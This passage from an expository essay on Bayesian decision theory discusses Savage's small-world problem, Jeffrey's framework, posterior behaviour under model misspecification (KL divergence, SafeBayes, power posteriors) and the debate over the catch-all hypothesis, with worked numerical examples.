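According to the formula for Q, the probability that bets reveal is the true one if the event makes no difference to how much better one prize is than another. This is Savage's equation (14), which must hold for every pair of prizes and for every event B in the small world with a probability above zero:

E(h − g | B) = E(h − g)

The commuter's small world fails this test because the car is worth 3 more than nothing if the office moves but only 2 more on average. In a pseudo-microcosm, the condition needs to be checked for only one pair of prizes with different average values. It would therefore hold if there were two prizes with different values, each worth the same in every grand-world state. Savage took some consolation from this, but a conversation with Francesco Brambilla had led him to admit that the idea of such a prize "takes the grand world pretty seriously".

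Savage thought that one could confidently assume the condition in some cases. When somebody draws numbered tickets from a drum, the numbers normally affect an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery. A car is worth the same to you whichever number comes up, unless you or somebody you have dealings with holds a ticket. In other words, the draw is statistically independent of everything that affects the value of the prizes. But Savage could not explain formally where this confidence came from, and he wished for a simple way to describe independence in terms of a person's preferences.

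Savage felt that the possibility of being deceived by a pseudo-microcosm that was not a microcosm was remote. But he conceded that he could not define a practical criterion for telling them apart, and he called this "ground for caution". He was probably right about lotteries, but his optimism is harder to share about events that matter to the agent apart from the bet. In his story about Jones, a family illness makes money more valuable, so a cash bet on illness would suggest that Jones thinks illness is more likely than he does. Decisions about health, work or war usually depend on events of this sort.

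Savage later told the economist Robert Aumann that this section reflected his awareness of the difficulty of assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, according to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016).

### Fewer constant acts

To compare the utilities of outcomes, Savage used *constant acts*, which yield the same outcome in every state. He needed one for each outcome, and some of these acts are implausible. In the omelet problem, one would have to produce a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu object, in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, that the agent would have to rank such an act alongside the acts that are actually available. In another of their examples, a traveller would have to consider arriving by plane on a day when the airline has cancelled the flight.

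They prove that two constant acts are enough if one is better than the other and utilities are needed only for acts with finitely many outcomes. The worse constant outcome gets a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1. Bets that use only these two outcomes determine the probabilities of all events. The utility of any other outcome comes from comparing two acts. The first yields that outcome in an event A where it can really occur, and the worse constant outcome otherwise. The second yields the better constant outcome in an event B within A, and the worse one otherwise. If B is chosen so that the two acts are equally good, the outcome's utility is the probability of B divided by the probability of A.

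Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.8. You are indifferent between two acts. One gives you a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and the other gives you the better constant outcome in part of that event, with a total probability of 0.6. Each gives you the worse constant outcome otherwise. The omelet's utility is then 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and you never have to imagine making it with a rotten egg. (This calculation covers outcomes that lie between the two constants, and similar ones cover the rest.)

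Gaifman and Liu make Savage's theory less demanding, but their method does not protect the agent from a misleading small world. All the probabilities now depend on one pair of outcomes. If the difference in value between them varies from state to state, as it does for the car and nothing, the bets will again yield Q instead of P. P4 can't detect the problem, because it is automatically true when there is only one pair to bet with. Savage's condition has to hold only for that pair, so the agent has less to check, but she still has to judge whether it holds from what she knows about the world outside the model.

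Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, changes the role of constant acts in a different way. His agent suspects that the model leaves something out, so she does not regard an outcome as equivalent to the act that supposedly yields it in every state. She values the act somewhat less than the outcome if the outcome is good, and somewhat more if it is bad. For some middling outcome, she values the two equally. Suppose this outcome is worth 5 and her trust in the model is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An act that supposedly yields an outcome worth 10 in every state is then worth 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 to her, and one that supposedly yields an outcome worth 0 is worth 1. Her trust can vary with the outcome but is not attached to particular states, so she can express a general suspicion of her model without having any idea which probability is wrong.

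### Acts and states as propositions

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey abandoned Savage's division between states, acts and outcomes. All three become propositions, such as "I hold the ticket" and "the office moves", and the agent can assign a probability and a desirability to each. The propositions form an *algebra*, which means that if it contains two propositions, it also contains "both", "either" and "not". The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that connects such probabilities and desirabilities with preferences. The desirability of a proposition X is an average over any set of propositions E₁, E₂, ... that exclude one another and together exhaust the possibilities:

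des(X) = Σ P(Eᵢ | X) × des(X and Eᵢ)

If being without a car counts as 0 for the commuter, then holding the ticket that wins the car if the office moves has desirability 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. Her real probability gives the right answer because "I win the car and the office moves" has its own desirability, so she never has to value the car at 2 wherever the office is. If the car would be worth 2 with a bus to the new office and 4 without one, and the two are equally likely, the average is still 3 and the ticket is still worth 1.5. The calculation gives the same result however finely she divides the possibilities, a property called *partition invariance*.

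In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) argues that any reasonable theory of choice must have this property. He says that Savage's formula is certain to be correct only for grand-world decisions, whose outcomes settle everything the agent cares about. This is compatible with Savage's result about pseudo-microcosms, where the formula ranks acts correctly but may need a probability other than the agent's own. In a chapter summary for *Evidential Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) calls Jeffrey's theory a neat solution to the small-world problem.

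Under this solution, preferences alone no longer determine a unique probability. Bolker showed that one can usually replace P(X) by P(X) × (1 + c × des(X)) for a suitable number c, and adjust the desirabilities to match, without changing any preference. On this scale, a proposition that is certain to be true has desirability 0. Suppose that the office moving has desirability 1 and the office staying has desirability −1, each with probability 0.5. Taking c = 0.5 gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, with new desirabilities of 1 and −3. Both versions fit the same preferences, as long as the original desirability of every proposition is safely above −2. So bets alone again can't determine whether her probability for the move is 0.5 or 0.75.

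Joyce replies that Savage obtained a unique probability only by making implausible assumptions, including constant acts. He would also ask the agent directly which of two propositions she is more confident of, and he describes conditions under which these judgements and her preferences together determine a single probability. This answers the commuter's problem well, because she can say that the move is as likely as not, but it works only for propositions that she can compare.

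*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an online essay in favour of Jeffrey's framework, recommends that the algebra contain every proposition the agent can entertain, including those about her own choices, and exclude whatever she considers impossible. It counts this as an advantage over Savage's theory, which requires her to rank acts such as one that would cause a nuclear war if it rains. Every proposition that remains has a probability above zero, so she obeys Cromwell's rule automatically. But if something she considers impossible is true, the algebra leaves it out.

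The same is true of possibilities she has not thought of. Suppose the commuter's firm may go bankrupt, but she has never considered this and assumes the office will either move or stay. Her valuations can still agree perfectly across every division of the possibilities she can make, because none of those divisions includes bankruptcy.

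## What a Bayesian comes to believe when no hypothesis is true

The commuter's failure to consider bankruptcy is a different kind of mistake from the one Savage analysed. Savage's small worlds can be *too coarse*, lumping together cases that differ in a way that matters, but every case still belongs to one of their states. Bankruptcy belongs to none of the commuter's states. Sometimes an agent could easily have described the missing case but gave it zero probability, and sometimes she has no way to describe it.

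| How the model is too small | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It is too coarse | One state covers both the future in which Jones gets his holiday and the one in which he does not | Divide the states more finely |
| It gives a hypothesis zero probability | The vet rules out an infection rate of 100 per cent | Give the hypothesis a positive prior |
| It cannot express a hypothesis | The inspector has not thought of contaminated strips | Think of the hypothesis |

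Statisticians call a hypothesis space *misspecified* if it does not contain the process that produces the data. *Realizability* is the assumption that it does. A model can also be misspecified because it is too coarse. Suppose the disease is much more common in one of the farmer's two barns, and the vet tests the barns one after the other. If all her hypotheses give every cow the same chance of infection, none of them describes how positive tests will cluster.

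In *Bayesian Theory* (1994), José Bernardo and Adrian Smith classified problems by how the agent regards its list of models, which they called M. In an *M-closed* problem, the agent believes that one of the models is true but does not know which. In an *M-complete* problem, the agent could state its full beliefs about the data but compares simpler models because those beliefs are too cumbersome to work with. In an *M-open* problem, the agent knows that every model on the list is wrong and cannot state its full beliefs either. Watson and Holmes (2015), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, call a problem *D-open* if somebody has to make a decision in this position. These labels describe what the agent thinks, which may be mistaken. The food inspector treated her problem as M-closed when she compared two kinds of kitchen, although the truth was not on her list.

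### The least bad hypothesis

Bayes' rule works in the same way whether or not the list contains the truth. To find out where it leads, one needs a measure of how wrong each hypothesis is. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log-likelihood that a hypothesis loses, per observation, compared with the true process:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × log[p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the true probability of observation x, q(x) is the probability the hypothesis gives it, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise.

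Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior probability concentrates on a limited set of hypotheses, which he called the *asymptotic carrier*. When the observations are independent and come from one fixed process, this set consists of the hypotheses in the prior's *support* (those the prior does not rule out) that have the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters.

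With two hypotheses, each observation adds the log of their likelihood ratio to the log odds. By the law of large numbers, the average amount added approaches the difference between the two KL divergences. The odds therefore grow exponentially in favour of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, even if that divergence is large.

Suppose that a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads with probability 0.4 or with probability 0.7. She begins with even odds. The KL divergence is about 0.020 for 0.4 and 0.087 for 0.7. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of 0.4 are

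(0.4 × 0.6)⁵⁰ / (0.7 × 0.3)⁵⁰ = (0.24 / 0.21)⁵⁰ ≈ 794

If exactly half of the tosses continue to land heads, her beliefs develop as follows:

| Tosses | Heads | Heads she would expect if 0.4 were true | Odds in favour of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 100 | 50 | 40 | 794 to 1 |
| 200 | 100 | 80 | 630,000 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 400 | about 10²⁹ to 1 |

A Bayesian who considers only 0.4 and 0.7 as possible probabilities of heads will grow more certain of 0.4 as she keeps tossing a fair coin. If 500 of the first thousand tosses are heads, that is more than six standard deviations above what 0.4 predicts, but 0.7 predicts the data even less well. Suppose she is then offered a bet that wins 0.8 units on tails and loses 1 on heads. She will accept it every time, because she calculates its expected value as 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08 per toss, but she will lose an average of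 0.1 units per toss, since its true expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1.

Jewson's (2026) review, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this kind of error with a poorly chosen prior. The influence of a prior normally fades as data accumulate, but more data generally do not correct a model that leaves out the truth.

### What "closest" means

The hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence is not always the closest by an ordinary measure of distance. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.1, and the agent's two hypotheses put that probability at 0.01 and 0.25. The first is nearer to 0.1, but after 10 heads in 100 tosses the odds are about 1,300 to 1 in favour of 0.25. KL divergence heavily penalises a hypothesis that gives a very low probability to something that happens fairly often.

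The penalty has no upper limit, since −log q(x) grows towards infinity as q(x) approaches zero. Jewson notes that a few unusual observations, or a small change in how the model treats extreme values, can therefore lead to very different conclusions. Suppose an agent models measurements as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and has a nearly flat prior for their mean. Ninety-nine measurements average 0, but somebody records the hundredth as 100 by mistake. Her estimate of the mean is then 1, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The traditional Bayesian remedy is a model that makes extreme values less improbable, so that a single one has less influence.

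Whether the closest hypothesis is good enough depends on the decision. Watson and Holmes consider a statistician who uses a symmetric normal distribution to model data that follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. With plenty of data, the statistician will estimate the average well but may be badly wrong about the probability of a particular range of values. Suppose the data are waiting times at a clinic, with an average of one hour. The closest normal distribution also has an average of one hour, so it is adequate for predicting the total waiting time of a thousand patients. But it implies that about one patient in 740 waits more than four hours, when the true figure is one in 55. It also gives negative waiting times a probability of 16 per cent.

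### Beliefs that never settle

Berk pointed out that the asymptotic carrier may contain more than one hypothesis, and gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any distribution over them. His later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct.

A tie between two hypotheses is enough to prevent convergence. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a fair coin and an agent whose only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. The two are equally wrong, but each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 203 heads and 197 tails, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of 0.8. Grünwald and van Ommen calculate that after any number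 of tosses n, the probability that the odds exceed 2 to the power √n/2, in one direction or the other, is greater than 0.32. For 400 tosses, that threshold is 1,024 to 1, and the probability of exceeding it is about 0.8. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails keeps returning to zero, so she will go on forever becoming confident of one hypothesis, losing that confidence and later becoming confident of the other.

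If the data do not come from one fixed random process, even an agent who considers every possible bias can fail to settle. Suppose she assumes that the tosses are independent and gives all biases from 0 to 1 equal prior density. Her probability that the next toss lands heads is then given by Laplace's *rule of succession*:

P(next toss is heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

The coin in fact produces one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each block twice as long as the last.

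| Block just completed | Heads so far | Tails so far | Probability that the next toss is the same again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 tails | 1 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 heads | 5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 8 tails | 5 | 10 | 0.65 |
| 16 heads | 21 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 32 tails | 21 | 42 | 0.66 |
| 64 heads | 85 | 42 | 0.67 |

At the end of each block, she gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that will not occur in the next one. She takes about a third of the new block to stop favouring the wrong side. Each block is twice as long as the last, so the time she spends in error doubles too. She is also confident in her estimates of the bias. After the block of 64 heads, about 98 per cent of her posterior probability is within 0.1 of a bias of two thirds, and after the 128 tails that follow, more than 99 per cent is within 0.1 of one third. Lindley's scientist, who used the same model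 for the sequence 010101..., ended up with a forecast that matched the long-run frequency, but the sequence of doubling blocks has no long-run frequency.

*Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that Bayes' rule puts almost no limit on how an agent's beliefs can change if her model of the evidence may be wrong, her prior rules nothing out, and the set of possible states is finite (or, more generally, compact). For example, an agent might begin with a probability of 0.5 that a drug works and move to 0.9 whatever the evidence. This could not happen if her model were correct, because her average posterior would have to equal her prior. But if she expected that half of the time the evidence would take her to 0.1, and such evidence never occurs, then each of her updates follows Bayes' rule. Molavi concludes that in many settings it may not be feasible to test whether someone is updating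 by Bayes' rule.

### Intervals that are too narrow

An agent whose best estimate is correct may still be wrong about how accurate that estimate is. Bayesians often report a *95 per cent credible interval*, a range that contains the unknown quantity with a posterior probability of 95 per cent. If the model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters, and there are plenty of data, the interval usually also has 95 per cent *coverage*, meaning that if one repeated the study many times, 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true value.

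Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that this agreement can fail when the model is wrong. With enough data, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on a good estimate of the closest hypothesis, but its width may be wrong. In their example, the agent assumes that measurements have a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is σ. Her 95 per cent interval for the mean extends 1.96/√n on either side of her estimate, where n is the number of measurements. To cover the true mean 95 per cent of the time, it would have to extend 1.96σ/√n.

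If σ is 3, her interval contains the true mean only 49 per cent of the time, and if σ is 10, only 16 per cent of the time. If σ is 0.5, her interval is wider than necessary and nearly always contains the mean. Collecting more data does not change these percentages, because the interval she reports and the one she needs shrink at the same rate. With 10,000 measurements and a σ of 3, her estimate will be very accurate, but her interval will still miss the true mean about half the time.

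In general, the width of the posterior depends on H, the curvature that measures how sharply the average log-likelihood falls away from the closest hypothesis. The variability of the estimate also depends on J, the variance of the log-likelihood's slope across observations. For a single parameter, the posterior variance is roughly 1/(nH), while the variance of the estimate across repeated studies is J/(nH²). The two agree if J = H, which holds when the model is correct. In the example, H is 1 and J is σ².

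### When the posterior avoids the best hypothesis

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested whether a misspecified agent finds the best hypothesis on her list within a reasonable time, as Berk's theorem may suggest. In the published version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, they used linear regression, one of the most widely used models in statistics. A linear regression represents a quantity Y as a weighted sum of other quantities, called covariates, plus random noise. Their agent could use up to 50 covariates and had a prior over how many to include. Under all her hypotheses, the noise had the same variance for every data point.

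In the simulated data this assumption was false. Each data point had an even chance of being one of two kinds. For the first kind, the computer set Y and all the covariates to exactly zero. For the second, it drew the covariates at random and set Y to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with a variance of 1/20. The best hypothesis on the list therefore used the four right covariates with the right weights, and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of point. The points at zero lie exactly on its predicted line, so they look harmless.

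The points at zero nevertheless made inference much worse. The posterior favoured models with far too many covariates, and the agent was overconfident about how accurate its predictions were. According to the longer 2014 version, its average squared error over the first hundred data points was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the researchers allowed 100 covariates instead of 50. The researchers therefore suspected that it would never recover with an unlimited number, although they did not prove this. When they removed the points at zero and gave all the data the same noise variance of 1/40, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well with either number of covariates. The curves they report are averages over 30 runs.

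Grünwald and van Ommen explain the failure by distinguishing *benign* from *bad* misspecification. A Bayesian forecast is a weighted mixture of the hypotheses' forecasts. Misspecification is bad if some such mixture is closer to the truth, in KL divergence, than any single hypothesis, and benign if none is. The coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7 is a bad case, because weights of 2/3 and 1/3 produce a forecast of exactly 0.5. The next toss changes those weights under Bayes' rule. But the regression has infinitely many hypotheses to mix, and a good mixture can last much longer.

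The complicated regression hypotheses agree where the covariates are zero and disagree elsewhere. Their mixture is therefore confident at zero and uncertain everywhere else, which imitates the unequal noise that no single hypothesis allows. A theorem of the statistician Andrew Barron guarantees that the mixture's total log-likelihood will not fall far below that of the best hypothesis, even if the model is wrong. Here the mixture did better than the best hypothesis, a result that Grünwald and van Ommen call *hypercompression*. By about the ninetieth data point in one run, its lead was so large that the agent's own prior gave a lead of that size a probability of less than one in ten trillion. So the agent assigned high probabilities to the data even though its estimates of Y were poor away from zero.

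The researchers describe the set-up as "evilly chosen". The effect shrinks but does not disappear if the easy points vary slightly instead of all lying exactly at zero. Several standard non-Bayesian model selection methods, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data. The experiment shows that an agent can have the best hypothesis on its list, with a substantial prior probability, and still avoid it for a long time, but it does not show that regression usually fails in this way.

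### Giving the evidence less weight

A common remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

P(H | E) = P(E | H)ʷ × P(H) / Σ P(E | Hᵢ)ʷ × P(Hᵢ)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses on the list. The result is called a *power posterior*, and the exponent w is often called the learning rate. Setting w to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 leaves the prior unchanged. With w at 0.5, a hundred tosses count as much as fifty would under Bayes' rule.

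Raising the likelihood to a power can correct the width of a credible interval. If the true standard deviation of the measurements is 3 and the agent assumes that it is 1, an exponent of 1/9 makes her interval three times as wide and restores its coverage to 95 per cent. But to choose this exponent, she would have to know or estimate the true standard deviation. If she is also estimating a second mean from measurements with a standard deviation of 0.5, and again assumes that it is 1, she would need an exponent of 4 for that mean. Jewson notes that a single exponent cannot in general give the right width for every parameter. Some recent methods adjust the shape of the log-likelihood instead.

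A small enough exponent w also prevents the failure in the regression experiment. To explain why, Grünwald and van Ommen construct a second list of hypotheses. For each original hypothesis, they multiply the true probability of every observation by (q/q*)ʷ, where q is the probability that hypothesis gives the observation and q* is the probability the best original hypothesis gives it. If w is small enough, the products for each hypothesis add up to at most 1, and assigning any shortfall to an outcome that never occurs turns them into probabilities. For the best hypothesis, the ratio is 1 and the products are the true probabilities, so the second list contains the truth. The power posterior on the original list is identical to the ordinary posterior on the second list, so the usual convergence theorems apply.

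For the fair coin, the best hypothesis is 0.4, and the products for 0.7 add up to 0.5 × (0.7/0.4)ʷ + 0.5 × (0.3/0.6)ʷ. This is 1.125 if w is 1, which is too large for a total probability, but 0.998 if w is 0.3. On the second list, the entry labelled "0.4" is the fair coin. The agent cannot learn the true probabilities from this list, because she would need to know them to write it. She still uses 0.4 in her forecasts. With an exponent of 0.5, her odds in favour of 0.4 are 28 to 1 after a hundred tosses instead of 794 to 1, but they reach 794 to 1 after two hundred.

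The right exponent depends on the unknown truth, so the agent has to estimate it. Grünwald and van Ommen use a method called *SafeBayes*, which tries a series of exponents from 1 down to 1/256. For each exponent, it forecasts every data point from the ones before it and adds up the losses. It scores the average loss of individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior, which is low only if most of the posterior probability is on good hypotheses. It doesn't score the mixture, because a mixture can do well through hypercompression. In the regression experiment, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was wrong, and only slightly worse when it was right. However, the exponent it chooses can depend on the order in which the data are listed, and the existing proof that the method works relies on restrictive conditions.

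Jewson describes several other ways to set the exponent, such as choosing it to give the right coverage in repeated samples. He also describes a justification for Bayesian updating that does not assume a correct model. Of all probability distributions over the hypotheses, the ordinary posterior minimises the sum of the average negative log-likelihood of the data and the KL divergence from the prior. If this sum is a reasonable measure of how good a set of beliefs is, the posterior is still a sensible choice when every hypothesis is false. The agent can also replace the negative log-likelihood with another loss, such as one that gives less weight to extreme observations. It will then usually settle on a different hypothesis from the same list. The new posterior may still have the wrong width, so the agent again needs to calibrate it.

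Grünwald and van Ommen write in the *Supplementary material* to the 2017 paper that an exponent can prevent hypercompression. It cannot help if the prior gives too little probability to the neighbourhood of the best hypothesis, or if the best hypothesis by KL divergence is a poor one for the agent's purpose, as with the long waits at the clinic. For understanding how the data arose, they regard SafeBayes mainly as a diagnostic tool, since an exponent well below 1 is a sign that the model is wrong and may need changing. Somebody still has to work out how to change it. A more flexible model may help, but Jewson cautions that even some very complex models may be misspecified.

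## The catch-all hypothesis

An agent can complete any list of hypotheses, without knowing what it lacks, by adding the catch-all hypothesis that none of the others is true. The list then covers every possibility as a matter of logic, whereas giving the evidence less weight does not add a missing hypothesis. If the catch-all's prior is above zero, the agent also obeys Cromwell's rule towards hypotheses she has not thought of yet, and she has some probability to give them when she does.

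The catch-all, written C here, brings two new numbers into Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [Σ P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) + P(E | C) × P(C)]

The sum runs over the stated hypotheses. P(C) is the agent's prior probability that the truth is not among them, and P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence in that case. Statisticians and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can supply these numbers.

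### An argument in London

*The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) records the discussion at a seminar at Birkbeck College in July 1959, where Savage spoke to statisticians about subjective probability. The British statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list of possibilities is complete. He said that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data, because somebody with more imagination or knowledge may always suggest another. He preferred to speak of likelihoods, which let one compare two hypotheses without considering any others.

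Savage answered that one can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of a particular observation given "something else" would be especially vague, which he called "an unpleasant reality". But he thought that the probability of "something else" was usually very small, and that the method would work well for anyone who could believe this in good faith. His example was the melting point of californium. There might not be one, because the metal might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass. A chemist can still use Bayes' rule to calculate a distribution for the melting point, assuming there is one. This requires neither the probability that there is no melting point nor the probability of the thermometer reading in that case.

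Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads given "something else". Lindley thought this was a red herring. He said that a posterior concerns only the hypotheses people have suggested, and that if somebody produces a brilliant new one tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett replied that this would be inconsistent, because the new hypothesis would have a prior of zero one day and a prior above zero the next. Lindley said the prior had never been zero, because he kept back a probability of ε for other hypotheses and his stated probabilities were conditional on none of those being true. Mathematicians normally use ε for a very small number, and Barnard pointed out that this one could be anything up to 1: "Choice of letter has an emotional significance." Lindley did not mind what value ε had, as long as it was not 1.

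Lindley's ε answers Bartlett's charge of inconsistency, but Barnard had another objection. Suppose a statistician considers one set of alternatives and concludes that a penny is unbiased with probability one third, then considers a different set for a second penny and reaches the same figure. Barnard saw no reason to act the same way in both cases, since each figure depends on its own unproved assumption. Lindley said that a third means a third, and that he would bet at 2 to 1. Barnard replied that this would make sense only if he knew that the assumption was true. Another participant, Jack Good, suggested a conditional bet, which is off if the assumption is false. Barnard agreed that one could make such a bet, but he wanted to know how strongly to believe a hypothesis as against "the rest of the universe". He regarded this as the only thing that probability claims to provide and likelihood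 does not.

In a commentary on an online reprint of the exchange, Barnard's *The “catch-all” factor*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo notes that a likelihood ratio can favour one hypothesis over another without providing evidence for either. It is also unclear whether a ratio has to reach 10, 50 or 800 to count as high.

### A small prior is not enough

The physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all in a 1970 account of scientific reasoning. He thought that experience of how difficult science is should lead people to leave a good deal of room for theories nobody has conceived, but he advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability. *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson 2024) quotes him as writing that each investigation establishes "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse", within which one can calculate probabilities.

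Savage therefore expected the probability of "something else" to be very small, while Shimony expected it to be fairly large. They may have had different problems in mind, since it is safer to assume that a substance has a melting point than that a fundamental theory is true. But even when the catch-all's prior is small, as Savage expected, it can still cause problems.

For example, suppose the food inspector had given the catch-all a prior of 0.01, and had given the careful kitchen and the negligent one 0.495 each. She then saw five positive tests out of five. The probability of the catch-all now depends on how likely she thinks this result would be if neither of her hypotheses were true:

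| What she assumes if neither hypothesis is true | Probability of five positives | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Every test comes out positive | 1 | 98% |
| All infection rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely | 1/6 | 91% |
| All sequences of five results are equally likely | 1/32 | 66% |
| A quarter of the dishes are infected | 0.001 | 6% |
| One dish in twenty is infected | 0.0000003 | 0.002% |

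With the same prior of 1 per cent, she could become almost certain either that both hypotheses are false or that one of them is true. The stated hypotheses have a combined probability of 9 per cent in the second row and 34 per cent in the third, although both rows look like neutral ways to express ignorance.

In 1990 the philosopher Wesley Salmon called this likelihood utterly intractable. The catch-all is equivalent to the claim that at least one of a long list of hypotheses is true, including all those nobody has thought of yet. Some of these hypotheses will be great future discoveries, and some of those will imply the present evidence, which then has a probability of 1 if they are true. But this does not determine the probability of the evidence under the catch-all as a whole. Salmon thought that estimating it would require guessing the future history of science.

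He also thought it illegitimate to ignore the likelihood. His solution was to compare theories in pairs, because the catch-all cancels out of the ratio between two posteriors. But that ratio gives no sign of how strong the catch-all is, as one of his own examples shows. In 1831 the Scottish physicist David Brewster discussed the dark lines that appear in the spectrum of sunlight after it has passed through certain gases. A gas may block light of one precise wavelength and let through light of almost the same wavelength. Neither the wave theory of light nor the particle theory, which Brewster preferred, could explain this. Salmon remarked that, with hindsight, the catch-all was looking very strong at this point, since the explanation was connected with the discoveries that later overthrew classical physics.

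In 1992 the philosopher John Earman described how an agent could make room for a new theory by "shaving off" part of the catch-all's probability for it and leaving the probabilities of the older theories alone. Earman objected that each new theory shrinks the catch-all's probability, so later theories start with less. For instance, if the catch-all begins with 0.2 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 0.1 and the tenth only about 0.0002. He also doubted that shaving off describes a scientific revolution well, since the new theory is radically unlike the old ones. The catch-all's probability could grow again if evidence favoured it, but to calculate by how much, the agent would need the likelihood of that evidence given the catch-all, which Salmon considered intractable.

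### The inspector's third hypothesis

Wenmackers and Romeijn try to keep the catch-all without giving it either number, an approach they call *open-minded Bayesianism*. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability distributions over the possible test results, so the catch-all contains every distribution that the stated hypotheses do not cover. In their example of the food inspector, it includes the distributions for all infection rates other than 1 and 20 per cent, as well as those in which one dish's result affects the probability of the next.

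With equal priors for the two kitchens and no catch-all, five positives had a marginal likelihood of about 0.00016, and they raised the probability of negligence to about 1 − 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. Then she thought of contaminated strips, which made five positives certain. If she gives this hypothesis the same prior as negligence, the ratio of their posteriors is

P(contaminated strips | E) / P(negligent kitchen | E) = 1 / 0.2⁵ = 3,125

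(The paper prints the symbol for the careful kitchen's rate in this ratio but uses the negligent kitchen's value.) Among the three hypotheses, negligence has fallen from near certainty to a probability of about 0.0003. If the strips are contaminated, she has learned nothing about the kitchen, because they would have turned positive anywhere.

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe two ways to represent this change. In the *vocal* version, the agent includes the catch-all in her calculations but uses symbols in place of numbers. If τ is its prior and x is the probability of five positives under it, each kitchen has a prior of (1 − τ)/2, and the probability of negligence after the tests is

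P(negligent kitchen | E) = ½(1 − τ) × 0.00032 / [(1 − τ) × 0.00016 + τx]

She can't work this out without knowing τ and x. But both cancel when she divides it by the corresponding expression for the careful kitchen, so she can still say that negligence is over three million times as probable as care. When she thinks of the strips, she splits τ into a prior for contamination and a smaller, still unknown prior for whatever remains. She then applies Bayes' rule to the old results as though she had held these priors before the tests.

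One drawback of the vocal version is that almost every probability contains an unknown. She cannot even calculate how much the tests have raised or lowered the probability of negligence, because the unknown factor in the posterior is different from the one in the prior. She also has to choose a prior for contamination after seeing the results that made her think of it. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that she could use objective information, such as a known frequency. If one pack of strips in a thousand is contaminated, for example, the odds in favour of contamination over negligence are about 6 to 1, instead of 3,125 to 1.

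In the *silent* version, the agent leaves the catch-all out of her calculations, and all her probabilities are conditional on one of the stated hypotheses being true. Lindley took this position in London. When she thinks of the strips, she gives contamination a posterior directly and scales down the other probabilities. The calculations are easier, but she has too much freedom, because she could choose 0.9 or 0.01 and nothing in the method requires her choice to reflect the five positive tests. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid, in which she is silent most of the time and becomes vocal when a new hypothesis comes up. In either version, the odds between the two kitchens stay the same when she adds the third hypothesis, a requirement that philosophers call reverse Bayesianism.

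They also reply to Earman that the reserve runs down only if τ has a definite value, and a humble agent can imagine it to be as close to 1 as she likes. In the inspector's case, suppose each kitchen starts with a prior of 0.4 and the catch-all with 0.2, and each new idea takes half of what is left in the catch-all. Contamination will then beat negligence by 1.5 to 1 if it is her tenth new idea, but lose by 21 to 1 if it is her fifteenth. Her conclusion would depend on how many other ideas she had first. Leaving τ unspecified removes this problem, but the agent then needs another basis for the new hypothesis's prior.

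Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their agent's beliefs are only conditional. She reasons as if the truth were on her list, without committing herself to that. Barnard's objection therefore still applies when she has to act. She can call off a bet on negligence if the strips turn out to be contaminated, but if she has closed the restaurant, the owner has already lost the business. Their method also has no rule for when to look for a new hypothesis, although they suggest that poor predictions may prompt the search.

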